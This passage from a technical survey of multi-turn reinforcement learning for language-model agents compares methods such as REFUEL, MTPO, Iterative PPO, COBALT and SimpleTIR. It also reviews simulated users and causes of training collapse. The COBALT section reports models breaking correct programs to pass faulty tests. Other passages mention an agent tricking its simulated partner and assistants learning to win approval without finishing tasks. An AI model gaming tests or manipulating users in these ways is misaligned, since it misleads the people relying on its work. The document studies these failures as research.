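In the double-charge example, asking about order numbers settles 80% of complaints and explaining at once settles 50%. The difference between the two scores in a pair is always −1, 0 or 1, but it averages 0.3, and minimising squared error fits that average. With η = 1, the odds of asking rise by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, so an agent that asked 20% of the time would then ask about 25% of the time.

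When Gao and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter model as the assistant, it won 70.4% of comparisons at turn 1 but only 55.4% at turn 5. The smaller REFUEL model had a higher win rate from turn 4 onwards, though the larger model had the higher average. This test used the same simulated user as training. In another test, with questions from a dataset of human conversations, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons and the best alternative won 80.2%. But those questions stay the same whatever the model replies, which makes the test easier than a real conversation.

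### Comparing whole conversations

REFUEL relies on a reward model that can give a conversation a numerical score. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) start from the simpler judgement of whether one complete conversation is better than another. They argue that raters cannot reliably judge single turns. For example, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a strategy that raises the final price. Numerical scores also cannot represent cyclic preferences, where judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

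In MTPO, the current policy generates two conversations from the same starting point. The reward is the probability that one is better than the other, as estimated by a preference model trained beforehand on comparisons. A critic makes one prediction per turn to assign credit, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Because both conversations come from the current policy, the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves.

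The researchers proved that an idealised version converges to a policy that no alternative beats on average, after accounting for the penalty. The proof treats every possible history separately, which is impossible for a language model. The practical version also leaves out one of the terms that limit each update.

The MTPO experiments trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters to play a teacher adapting to a student's way of learning. A second T5 model played the student, and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the example conversations and the preferences. In the main baseline, a judge compared two replies at each turn by their likely effect on the whole conversation.

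Gemini Ultra preferred the best version of MTPO to this baseline in 72% of comparisons with the smaller model and about 95% with the larger one. A version that learned ordinary numerical scores for complete conversations won 55% and 82% of comparisons, respectively. Judging whole conversations therefore helped even without MTPO's self-play, especially with the larger model. But no people took part, so the experiment measures how well the models learned Gemini's preferences.

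A second baseline continued the conversation to its end from each of the two replies before judging them. It still lost to full multi-turn training, which won 59% of comparisons when it used numerical scores. Lang and colleagues suggest that such judgements go out of date during training, because a reply's value depends on how the model will behave in later turns.

### Predicting the outcome

One way to keep these judgements current is to collect new conversations after each round of training. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for an assistant at Meta that suggests messages for businesses to send to customers. The business can accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The reward is 1 if the customer eventually does what the business wants, such as making a purchase, and 0 otherwise.

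The developer first deploys the current policy and records complete conversations, then trains a model to predict the final outcome from each history and suggested message. This prediction is the quantity Q in the definition of the advantage. The step is ordinary reward-model training with the final outcome as the label. Next, the developer trains the policy with single-turn PPO, using Q as the reward model and the recorded histories as prompts. The developer then deploys the new policy and repeats the process.

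If Q is accurate, the support agent's question scores 0.8 and its immediate explanation scores 0.5. PPO can then train the agent to ask the question, and the rest of the conversation doesn't have to be generated because the score already accounts for it.

The method's guarantee requires the new policy π′ to choose replies that are at least as good on average as the old policy's, judged by the old policy's Q, after every possible history h:

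E_(a∼π′)[ Q^π(h, a) ] ≥ E_(a∼π)[ Q^π(h, a) ]

The new policy is then at least as good as the old one over the whole conversation. If using it for one turn before returning to the old policy does no harm, neither does using it for two turns, and the same reasoning extends to every later turn.

ArCHer and Iterative PPO work in similar ways, but ArCHer updates its critic continually, while Iterative PPO fits its Q-function to recorded outcomes and then holds it fixed. Iterative PPO therefore needs fewer networks and avoids errors from bootstrapping, but every improvement requires another deployment.

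Q is also reliable only for the kinds of message that appear in the records. If the current policy nearly always explains, the records contain too few questions for Q to score one reliably. The November 2025 version of the paper contains proofs but no experimental results, though Jiang and colleagues said they were testing the assistant on live traffic.

### Training on one attempt at a time

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem further for writing programs. The agent writes a program, sees the result of one failing test and tries again. A developer can replay this environment as often as needed, but complete episodes are slow because each attempt must wait for the previous one. *COBALT* therefore trains the model on its next attempt and ignores everything after that.

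The method assumes one-step recoverability. After each attempt, the agent's score is the share of hidden tests that its latest program passes. A bad program scores poorly, but the agent can discard it and write a correct one on the next turn. Under the best possible policy, a mistake therefore costs at most one turn's score:

−1 ≤ A*(h, a) ≤ 0

where A* is the advantage under that policy.

The training data comes from a reference model, which makes 16 separate runs at each problem, with up to three attempts per run. The developers keep only runs that contain at least one correct program, remove the easiest problems, and keep at most four runs for each remaining problem. They then cut these runs into partial histories. During training, the model writes several candidates for the next program after each history, and GRPO compares their immediate scores.

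Chen and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Training with Cobalt raised the share of correct programs after repeated attempts from 22.7% to 31.7% for R1-Distill and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3. Single-turn reinforcement learning alone reached 27.7% and 34.7%, roughly half of the improvement, without using partial histories. The models trained with Cobalt kept improving over eight turns, although they were trained on at most three.

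On the fourth attempt, the Qwen3 model solved 34.9% of problems, compared with published results of 30.5% and 33.1% for two methods that generate complete episodes during training. Chen and colleagues caution that the methods used different training data and settings. The comparison suggests that Cobalt is competitive, but it can't show that a model learns as much from single attempts as from complete episodes.

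The partial histories come from a reference model, so they bring back covariate shift. Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting loss that grows with the number of turns and with how far the policy drifts from the reference model. Cobalt also depends on the reference model succeeding sometimes. Training raised the success rate from 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where the reference model succeeded in a quarter to half of its runs, but only from 2.1% to 7.9% on problems where it succeeded in fewer than a quarter.

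Stored histories are also easy to edit. The team found that models often broke correct programs to pass faulty tests, and that training made this worse. On one set of problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 identified 229 such changes by the original Qwen3 model and 855 by the trained one. Adding faulty test results to some of the stored histories reduced the number to 85 and required no new episodes. The model then did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because it had become less likely to act on correct feedback.

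### Practising with simulated users

REFUEL and MTPO can replay conversations because a language model plays the other person. The simulated person has no memory of earlier attempts and can answer thousands of versions of the same message. Researchers can also give it a private goal that the assistant must discover, which lets them train the assistant to ask questions.

But simulated users are often easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests. Agents appeared more successful with the simulators than with people. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction.

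*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were also least representative of speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an assistant trained with them may serve those customers worse.

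Such errors are more serious in training than in testing, because the policy can learn to exploit them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulator tends to agree with the assistant's mistakes, the assistant may learn to win approval without completing the task. ArCHer's agent did something similar when it tricked its simulated partner into naming the city.

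In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more realistic simulator produces a better assistant. They used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations of up to five turns, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to chatbots. Two other language models, given the user's goal, scored each conversation.

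The team then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn, the participants chose the better reply and continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with user model based on real messages, against untrained assistant | 58.1% |
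| Trained with user model based on real messages, against role-play-trained assistant | 57.3% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, but showed no measurable improvement with real people. It scored 72.9 with the simulator based on real messages, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained on that simulator.

On WildBench, a set of real user requests, enlarging the simulator based on real messages, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0%. But switching to a newer, larger role-playing model with 32 billion parameters brought no statistically significant gain. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5 was not much better at imitating particular users than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. General ability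 evidently does little to make a model behave like a typical user.

Real messages therefore seem well worth collecting, even if live training is impractical. But Suh and colleagues used small assistants, and their participants worked only on writing tasks. On WildBench, the choice between these two simulators made no significant difference for mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The study also didn't train any assistant on live conversations, so it is unclear how much worse training with even the better simulator is than training with real people.

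### How much worse models do over several turns

If single-turn training leaves models unprepared for conversation, they should do worse when a task arrives over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarising documents. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Average performance was 39% lower than when models received the complete instructions at once.

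The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models remained fairly capable at their best, with scores in the best tenth of attempts falling by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then stick too closely to their early answers.

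A further test suggests that these early answers still hurt performance after the model has all the information. When the user repeated all the information in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. But it scored 90.9 when it received the same information in a single message with no earlier conversation. The remaining gap must come from something in the earlier conversation, and the model's own answers are a likely cause.

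Newer models still show a decline, though the tests vary too much to say whether it has shrunk. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used a similar method on five models and measured drops of 14 to 22 percentage points. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested frontier models in conversations where users clarified, rejected or revised a request. The models did worse than in matched single-turn controls, and the losses could persist or deepen as the dialogue continued.

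In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up. But the judge could not see the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down some correct answers that relied on those results.

Gao and colleagues attribute models' difficulties with long conversations to single-turn training. The habit of answering too soon fits that explanation, since training on single replies may favour answers that look complete. But these measurements compare finished models, which differ in size, data and many other respects. Researchers would need to train copies of one model in different ways and give them all the same test to identify the cause. REFUEL's four-way comparison comes closest to this, and shows that the training method can affect performance in later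 turns, but not how much of the decline in commercial models comes from single-turn training.

Other explanations are plausible. *MARS-Bench* (2025) presented identical sports commentary either as 20 turns or as one message, and most models did worse with 20 turns. The paper suggests that the markers separating turns take up some of the model's attention. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models misread what users want, and reports that a method aimed at this misreading substantially reduces the decline.

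Further training might help whatever the original cause. *Found in Conversation* (2026), for example, uses a model's own behaviour on complete instructions to train it to respond when the same information is given in pieces. If this works, it would suggest that the model already has the necessary skills, but it would not prove that single-turn RLHF stopped it from using them.

### Plans that need several unusual steps

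Cobalt gives up the most for simplicity because it rewards only the immediate result of each turn. Ignoring later effects is less of a problem in programming, where a failed program can be replaced on the next turn, than in customer service, where a customer who receives the wrong refund may not come back. Even in programming, the immediate reward could discourage an agent from writing a test program that reveals the cause of a bug but doesn't fix it.

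Iterative PPO and REFUEL account for later turns, but they score each reply by how the current policy would continue the conversation. Suppose some complaints are best handled by two unusual steps, asking for order numbers and then comparing delivery addresses. The agent takes the first step in 5% of conversations and follows it with the second 5% of the time. Taking both steps settles 90% of these complaints, while anything else settles 50%.

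The first step then has an expected success rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52%. If the extra question makes one customer in 20 leave, the rate falls to 49.4%, slightly worse than not asking. Training would therefore make the first step rarer, even though the complete plan would settle about 86% of complaints.

The agent could still discover the plan, because it can learn to compare addresses from the conversations in which it does ask. Once it compares them reliably, asking becomes worthwhile. But only one conversation in 400 contains both steps, or about 25 in a batch of 10,000, so asking may become too rare before the agent has learned to compare addresses.

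Ordinary multi-turn policy-gradient methods have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods do not explore strategically, and their guarantee for REFUEL covers only policies whose behaviour is represented in the training data. The problem is worse for Iterative PPO when each new batch requires another deployment. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data by randomly changing the assistant's tone, message length and use of emoji. This would help Q estimate the value of differently written messages, but seems unlikely to produce a new two-step plan.

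More ambitious experiments on real customers would give some of them worse service. Simulated users avoid this, but a long plan depends on how they react at each turn. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with a role-playing user to one trained with the simulator based on real messages. When that simulator played the user in testing, the first assistant fell further behind as the conversation went on. The gap stayed roughly constant when a role-playing user took part instead, so that test alone would have missed the growing difference.

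## Why training runs collapse

A support agent in training might improve for 100 updates and then, within 20 more, start sending every customer the same meaningless message. Researchers call this collapse. A model keeps what it has learned when a run levels off, but a collapse can leave it worse than before training. Li and colleagues' GRPO runs collapsed on WebShop and Sokoban, and other researchers have since proposed several causes, some of which contradict each other.

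### What a collapse looks like

Training programs record a few numbers at every update. The most useful are the average reward, the share of outputs in a valid format, and the gradient norm, which indicates how much the latest batch would change the model's weights. Many programs also record the distance between the current model and the starting model, and the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely.

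*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a typical collapse in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on ALFWorld's household tasks. Two training methods with loose limits on the size of updates learned faster than GRPO at first. Around update 130, their gradients and the policy's distance from its earlier versions jumped, fewer outputs followed the required format, and success rates fell sharply.

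These signs appear at almost the same time, so they are little help in finding the cause. Very large updates and malformed text, for example, can each cause the other. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs and tried to prevent each suspected cause separately.

### Repeating what once earned a reward

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) studied collapse in four small environments: WebShop, Sokoban, Frozen Lake and a single-turn betting game. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice, and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. In one version of the betting game, the agent chooses between Phoenix, which always gives a reward of 0.15, and Dragon, which gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Dragon has the higher average reward, 0.25, but usually gives less than Phoenix.

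The main experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, except on WebShop, where they used a 3-billion-parameter one. On Sokoban and the betting game, PPO and GRPO both improved at first and then collapsed, though PPO lasted longer. GRPO was more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake, perhaps because the player's random slips make future rewards hard for PPO's critic to predict. Neither method collapsed on WebShop.

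Before training, the model gave varied reasons for preferring Dragon or Phoenix. After 150 updates, it wrote only that it would pick Dragon, in nearly the same words each time. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap". The model learns from its own output, so a phrase that appears in rewarded episodes becomes more common in the next batch, where it can earn more reward. Dragon was the better choice, so the repetition did no immediate harm. But an agent that always responds in the same way has no alternatives to compare and can't easily discover a mistake.

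The spread of rewards across attempts at the same task often fell before performance did. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped at update 40, and the average reward collapsed and the gradients spiked at update 90. In the betting game, the spread reached its lowest point around update 70, the reward peaked at 120, and the gradients spiked at 170. In Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together around update 10, so there was no early warning.

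The spread of rewards can also fall because the agent is succeeding more often. With a pass-or-fail reward, raising the success rate from 50% to 95% cuts the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.22. The Frozen Lake agent was close to its best performance when the warning appeared. A developer who stopped every run at this warning would stop some that were going well.

By default, the researchers' stabilised method, StarPO-S, trains only on the quarter of tasks whose rewards vary most. It also removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while keeping the lower limit at 0.8. With the higher limit, successful but unusual actions can become common faster. If the support agent asks about order numbers 20% of the time, one batch can raise that to 25.6% instead of 24%.

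With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it throughout the experiment. Filtering helped GRPO less and made little difference on WebShop, where the spread was already high.

Stable training did not guarantee good results. StarPO-S solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles, while a model trained to imitate 1,000 computer-generated examples solved 74.6%. On Frozen Lake, the two did nearly the same, at 21.8% and 23%.

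On Sokoban, the model's reasoning also shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. In one successful episode, the agent wrote that it needed to push the target, which cannot move, yet it received the full reward because the box ended up in the right place. An outcome reward does little to keep a model's reasoning accurate, or even related to the task.

### Reasoning that ignores the task

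Several of the same researchers then found a failure that is harder to spot, which they call template collapse. In *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), models kept varying their reasoning but stopped adapting it to the task. A support agent with this problem might write many different paragraphs about checking the details carefully, each of which would fit any complaint.

Entropy can't detect template collapse because it measures variety without measuring relevance. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, then

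H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is its variety for a given input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much can be learned about the input from the reasoning.

Suppose the support agent receives two equally common complaints, a double charge and a missing parcel. At first, it is equally likely to consider order numbers or a bank hold for the double charge, and the tracking record or the delivery address for the parcel. After template collapse, it chooses at random among the same four general remarks for either complaint.

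| Measure | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Variety for one complaint, H(Z \| X) | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Total variety, H(Z) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information, I(X; Z) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A developer who monitored only entropy would see it rise or stay the same, even though the agent's reasoning had become useless. The mutual information between the complaint and the reasoning falls to zero, because the reasoning no longer helps a reader guess the complaint.

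Calculating mutual information exactly is impractical for long texts, so a matching test takes its place. For each piece of reasoning, the test calculates how likely the model would be to write it after each prompt in the batch, then checks whether the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the input would match correctly about 1.6% of the time.

During training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, matching accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy remained high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure tested had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Mutual information is therefore a helpful warning sign, but a developer could not use it to predict the result of a run with much confidence.

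The researchers blame template collapse on tasks where every attempt earns nearly the same reward, which leaves the advantages close to zero. They show that the part of the gradient that comes from the task, g_task, has an upper limit:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ C √Var(R | x)

Here Var(R | x) is the variance of rewards for task x, and C does not depend on that variance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model and the bonus for keeping entropy high apply at full strength regardless of this variance. They push the model in much the same way on every task, so they can gradually erase the differences between its responses to different tasks.

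The remedy is again to filter by reward variance, but the number of tasks kept can change with each batch. The program keeps the highest-variance tasks until their variances add up to a chosen share of the batch's total, often 90%. If four tasks have variances of 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, it keeps the first two. Filtering also saves time because fewer episodes enter the update.

With PPO, filtering raised the 3-billion-parameter model's peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. Two other comparisons with this model and the same batch layout showed gains of 8 and 11 points. The average gain over four tasks was 6.9 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.1. These are peak scores, so they don't show whether a run later collapsed.

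The researchers tested this explanation more directly by sorting Sokoban tasks into quarters by reward variance and training a separate model on each. Models trained on the two high-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, while the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The mutual-information score fell from 0.95 in the highest quarter to 0.73 in the lowest, but entropy was similar, at 2.02 and 1.87. Reward variance clearly affected performance, but models also learn less about how to succeed from low-variance tasks, so the experiment doesn't prove that templates caused the poor results.

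Another result casts doubt on mutual information as a general measure of a training run's health. When the team kept every task but trained only on the eight best and eight worst attempts at each, the success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A model can therefore improve, at least for a time, while its reasoning becomes less specific to the task.

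How much filtering helps also depends on what causes the variance in reward. As Frozen Lake became more slippery, the benefit of filtering shrank, then disappeared when moves were 80% to 100% random and differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

### Tool output and improbable tokens

Program output and web pages can look very different from the text a model would normally write. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimpleTIR* that this difference destabilises multi-turn training. They trained Qwen base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading the results, over five turns at first and later up to ten.

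In one comparison, training on a single-turn version of the task went smoothly, while ordinary multi-turn training produced repeated gradient spikes and then collapsed. In one failed multi-turn episode, the model's first reply consisted of tokens to which it assigned high probability. After tool output entered the context, improbable tokens began to appear in the second and third replies, and the fourth was nonsense. Training already excluded the tool output from the update, but that output remained in the context for later replies, along with the model's own increasingly strange text.

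The researchers then calculated how an improbable token affects the gradient. For a token c whose update PPO has not clipped, the gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores is proportional to

ρ |A| √( 1 − 2P(c) + Σ_j P(j)² )

where P gives the probability of each possible token, A is the advantage and ρ is the importance ratio. The ratio can't exceed 2 for a token whose probability began at 0.5. For a token that began at 0.00001, it could in principle reach 100,000. PPO does not clip high ratios when the advantage is negative, so an improbable token in a failed episode can produce an enormous gradient if other updates happen to make it more likely.

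The square root also tends to be larger for improbable tokens. It is 0.14 if the chosen token had a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative had the other 0.1. It is 1.41, ten times as much, if the chosen token had a probability of 0.001 and the alternative had 0.999.

Xue and colleagues noticed that failing episodes often contained a "void turn", a reply with neither a complete program nor a final answer. Their remedy, SimpleTIR, leaves every episode with such a turn out of the update, regardless of the probabilities described above. The table shows the highest score that SimpleTIR and several alternatives reached within 1,000 updates on two mathematics tests, using the 7-billion-parameter model.

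| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Filtering by low token probability | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Filtering by high importance ratio | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stopping at a void turn but still learning from the episode | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| SimpleTIR | 50.5 | 88.4 |

A model trained without tools scored 22.1 on AIME, so ordinary multi-turn training had made the Python interpreter useless or slightly harmful. SimpleTIR more than doubled the score. Stopping episodes at the void turn was not enough, which suggests that much of the damage came from training on these failed episodes.

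The two filters aimed directly at improbable tokens, the suspected cause, barely helped. Xue and colleagues say that the filters' thresholds are hard to tune and that the filters don't fix credit assignment. This is plausible, but it means the experiment is stronger evidence for removing void turns than for improbable tokens as the cause.

The rule also needs changing for other kinds of tasks. Taken literally, it would discard any conversation in which the support agent asks the customer a question, because a question is neither a program nor a final answer.

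### Broken tool calls

Language models use control tokens to mark where a tool call begins or a turn ends. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced a sudden form of collapse to these tokens. They used GRPO to train two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 tool-use questions from BFCL. The models received a positive reward only if they completed the whole interaction correctly.

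At first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote valid tool calls and ordinary replies. Then stray tool-call markers appeared inside the replies. By the end, most outputs were just a marker that opened a tool call and then one that ended the turn. The model's BFCL score fell from 3.5% before training to zero, and the other model's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

To find out whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model had lost its ability to use tools, the researchers tested it on ACEBench, which contains unfamiliar tools. They tested it in both the format from its training and a different one. They also tested versions trained with a combination of reinforcement learning and imitation.

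| Training of the 1.5B model | BFCL | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 0 | 24.75 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Alternating, with corrected failures | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Alternating, with corrections and written reviews | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The collapsed model scored zero in the format it was trained on but almost matched the untrained model in a different format. GRPO had evidently damaged its use of the training format without removing its basic ability to use tools. The multi-turn part of ACEBench can't show whether its skills on longer tasks survived, because the untrained model also scored zero on that part in the different format.

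The last two methods alternate between reinforcement learning and imitation. After some reinforcement learning, they collect the questions on which every attempt failed and train the policy on the correct solutions. The second method also has a language model review the attempts, and trains the policy on the reviews. Both methods prevented the collapse. Adding correct solutions to GRPO's groups gave a BFCL score of only 1.5, and giving the policy hints while it generated episodes left the score at zero.

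The timing of the imitation mattered especially for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Imitation alone scored 20%, but following it with reinforcement learning reduced the score to zero. Alternating the two scored 23.25% with corrected failures and 19.5% with both corrected failures and reviews. Reinforcement learning therefore added little for this model, even when it remained stable.

Hao and colleagues suggest that the larger model's thinking mode disrupted its training. They disabled that mode by inserting an empty reasoning section while the model generated its replies, but removed the section before the update. They may therefore have trained the model on its replies in a slightly different context from the one it wrote them in, which could have contributed to the collapse.

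The fixes also made the model less flexible. All the versions trained partly by imitation did worse than the untrained model on ACEBench, especially in the different tool format. A developer who always uses one format might accept that loss, but one who sells a general assistant probably could not.

A format check would quickly catch this kind of collapse but not template collapse, since the *RAGEN-2* runs could have nearly perfect formatting even with very low mutual information. The two diagnoses are therefore compatible and probably describe different failures.

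### Learning too much from failed attempts

*ARLArena* attributes the collapses to how strongly updates push the model away from failed attempts. Standard clipping stops a failed episode from pushing a token's probability down once that probability has fallen by 20%. Of the two methods that collapsed around update 130, CISPO keeps a limited gradient for such tokens, and the other, a form of soft clipping, weakens the push gradually instead of stopping it.

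As the soft-clipping run collapsed, a growing share of its tokens fell below the usual lower limit, and most of those tokens came from failed episodes. The researchers then excluded failed replies whose average probability had fallen too far. They also tried two better-known remedies. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld.

| Method | No remedy | Stronger penalty for drifting | Larger update batches | Excluding these failed replies |
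|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISPO | 54.4% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 78.9% |
| Soft clipping | 25.2% | 48.1% | 64.3% | 76.9% |

Removing the suspected replies stopped the collapse in both methods, which is better evidence that they caused it than a correlation in the logs. GSPO, which clips according to a reply's average ratio instead of each token's, reached 78.6% without this remedy, compared with 62.4% for ordinary GRPO.

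Xue and colleagues also blame failed episodes, but they point to tokens whose ratios become too high, while *ARLArena* points to replies whose ratios are already low. Both could be right, since standard clipping leaves high ratios unrestricted when the advantage is negative, and the looser methods also let low ratios keep influencing the model. The methods that collapsed in *ARLArena* may therefore have had an additional problem that SimpleTIR's version of GRPO did not have.

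Turn-PPO offers a third explanation, that GRPO gives easy and difficult turns the same advantage. The *ARLArena* results partly support this. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation, reached 81.1% on ALFWorld. But it did slightly worse than GRPO on WebShop and Sokoban, so better credit assignment was not a complete solution.

### Remedies that help one run and hurt another

Reward filtering helped in most of the *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2* experiments. But *ARLArena* tested a related filter, which replaces groups in which every attempt has the same outcome, and found that adding it to GRPO lowered the success rate on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 49.6%.

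In the experiments, many groups failed early in training because of formatting errors. No attempt in those groups completed the task, but the groups still contained useful information about the correct format, which filtering removed. This would matter less in an environment where every failed attempt had a valid format.

The filter worked better with GiGPO on average. It raised success from 56.6% to 76.8% on WebShop and from 82.7% to 86.2% on Sokoban, but lowered it from 81.1% to 60.6% on ALFWorld. *ARLArena* calls the combination beneficial, which is true on average but would be poor advice for a developer whose task resembles ALFWorld.

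*RAGEN-2* suggests dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' reward variances by their mean before using its filter. In two Sokoban experiments this ratio was above 1, and filtering helped. In a Frozen Lake experiment with GRPO it was 0.33, and filtering lowered success by 5 points. A low ratio means the tasks are all about equally informative, so the filter mostly throws away useful data. Three experiments are too few to establish a reliable threshold, but the check takes almost no computation.

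Studies also disagree about the penalty for drifting from the starting model. StarPO-S removes it, and *RAGEN-2* attributes part of the template collapse to it. Li and colleagues found that removing it made little difference to their crashes. Yet *ARLArena* reports that adding it while building the baseline raised GRPO's success on ALFWorld by 18 points.

The results may conflict because the penalty helps early in training, when it keeps the model from forgetting how to write valid outputs, but hurts once most rewards are nearly identical. None of these experiments tests this by changing the penalty partway through training.

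*ARLArena* also combines clipping of whole replies, GiGPO's advantage estimates and filtering in a method called SAMPO. SAMPO had the best results in the paper's comparison, with 92.7% on ALFWorld, 77.7% on WebShop and 88.9% on Sokoban. Its ALFWorld score was 14 points higher than that of GSPO alone, which suggests that the parts work well together, even though filtering had hurt GRPO and GiGPO on that task.

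### Variation between random seeds

The same method can also succeed in one run and fail in another. A random seed determines the chance events in a run, such as which starting situations the environment generates. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using three environment seeds each. The table shows average success rates and their variation between seeds.

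| Method | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 8B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 69.5 ± 8.0 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 80.7 ± 6.4 |
| GiGPO | 73.8 ± 3.0 | 77.9 ± 4.9 | 80.5 ± 2.4 | 85.2 ± 4.8 |
| GiGPO with filtering | 74.0 ± 8.2 | 78.4 ± 5.1 | 80.9 ± 1.4 | 89.1 ± 4.8 |
| T2PO | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 82.4 ± 0.6 | 90.2 ± 1.4 | 92.4 ± 1.4 |

T2PO's results varied much less on WebShop, which supports the claim that it makes training more stable. However, there were only three seeds, and T2PO's lead over filtered GiGPO with the larger model on ALFWorld is smaller than the variation in filtered GiGPO's results. Under GRPO, the larger model's results were no more consistent than the smaller model's.

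*T2PO* attributes collapse to "hesitation", in which the model keeps reasoning within a turn after its predictions have stopped changing and repeats actions across turns that make no progress. Both behaviors produce tokens that add noise to the update without helping the agent.

T2PO tracks the model's uncertainty by combining entropy with a measure of confidence in its most likely next tokens. When this signal barely changes over a stretch of reasoning, T2PO makes the model stop thinking and act. If the signal is almost the same in two consecutive turns, T2PO discards the second turn and has the model try again.

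On WebShop, T2PO reached a success rate of 81.6%, compared with 76.2% for SimpleTIR's rule of removing episodes with void turns. A fixed limit on the length of reasoning did almost as well as T2PO, at 79.2%, so much of the advantage may come from preventing very long reasoning. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that GRPO stopped crashing on WebShop when they turned long reasoning off.

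The two parts of T2PO also seem to depend on each other. Success fell to 63.7%, below ordinary GiGPO, when T2PO ended reasoning early but didn't repeat turns. It was 73.3%, about the same as GiGPO, when T2PO repeated turns but didn't end reasoning early. If long reasoning were the only cause of instability, ending it early should have helped by itself.

Differences between set-ups can be even larger than differences between seeds. GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 77.4% on ALFWorld in *T2PO* but 62.4% in *ARLArena*. On WebShop, it scored 68.6% and 57.7%. The scores differed this much even though both papers began with imitation, penalised invalid formats and shared some researchers. SAMPO's slightly higher score on ALFWorld and T2PO's slightly higher score on WebShop therefore don't show which method is better.

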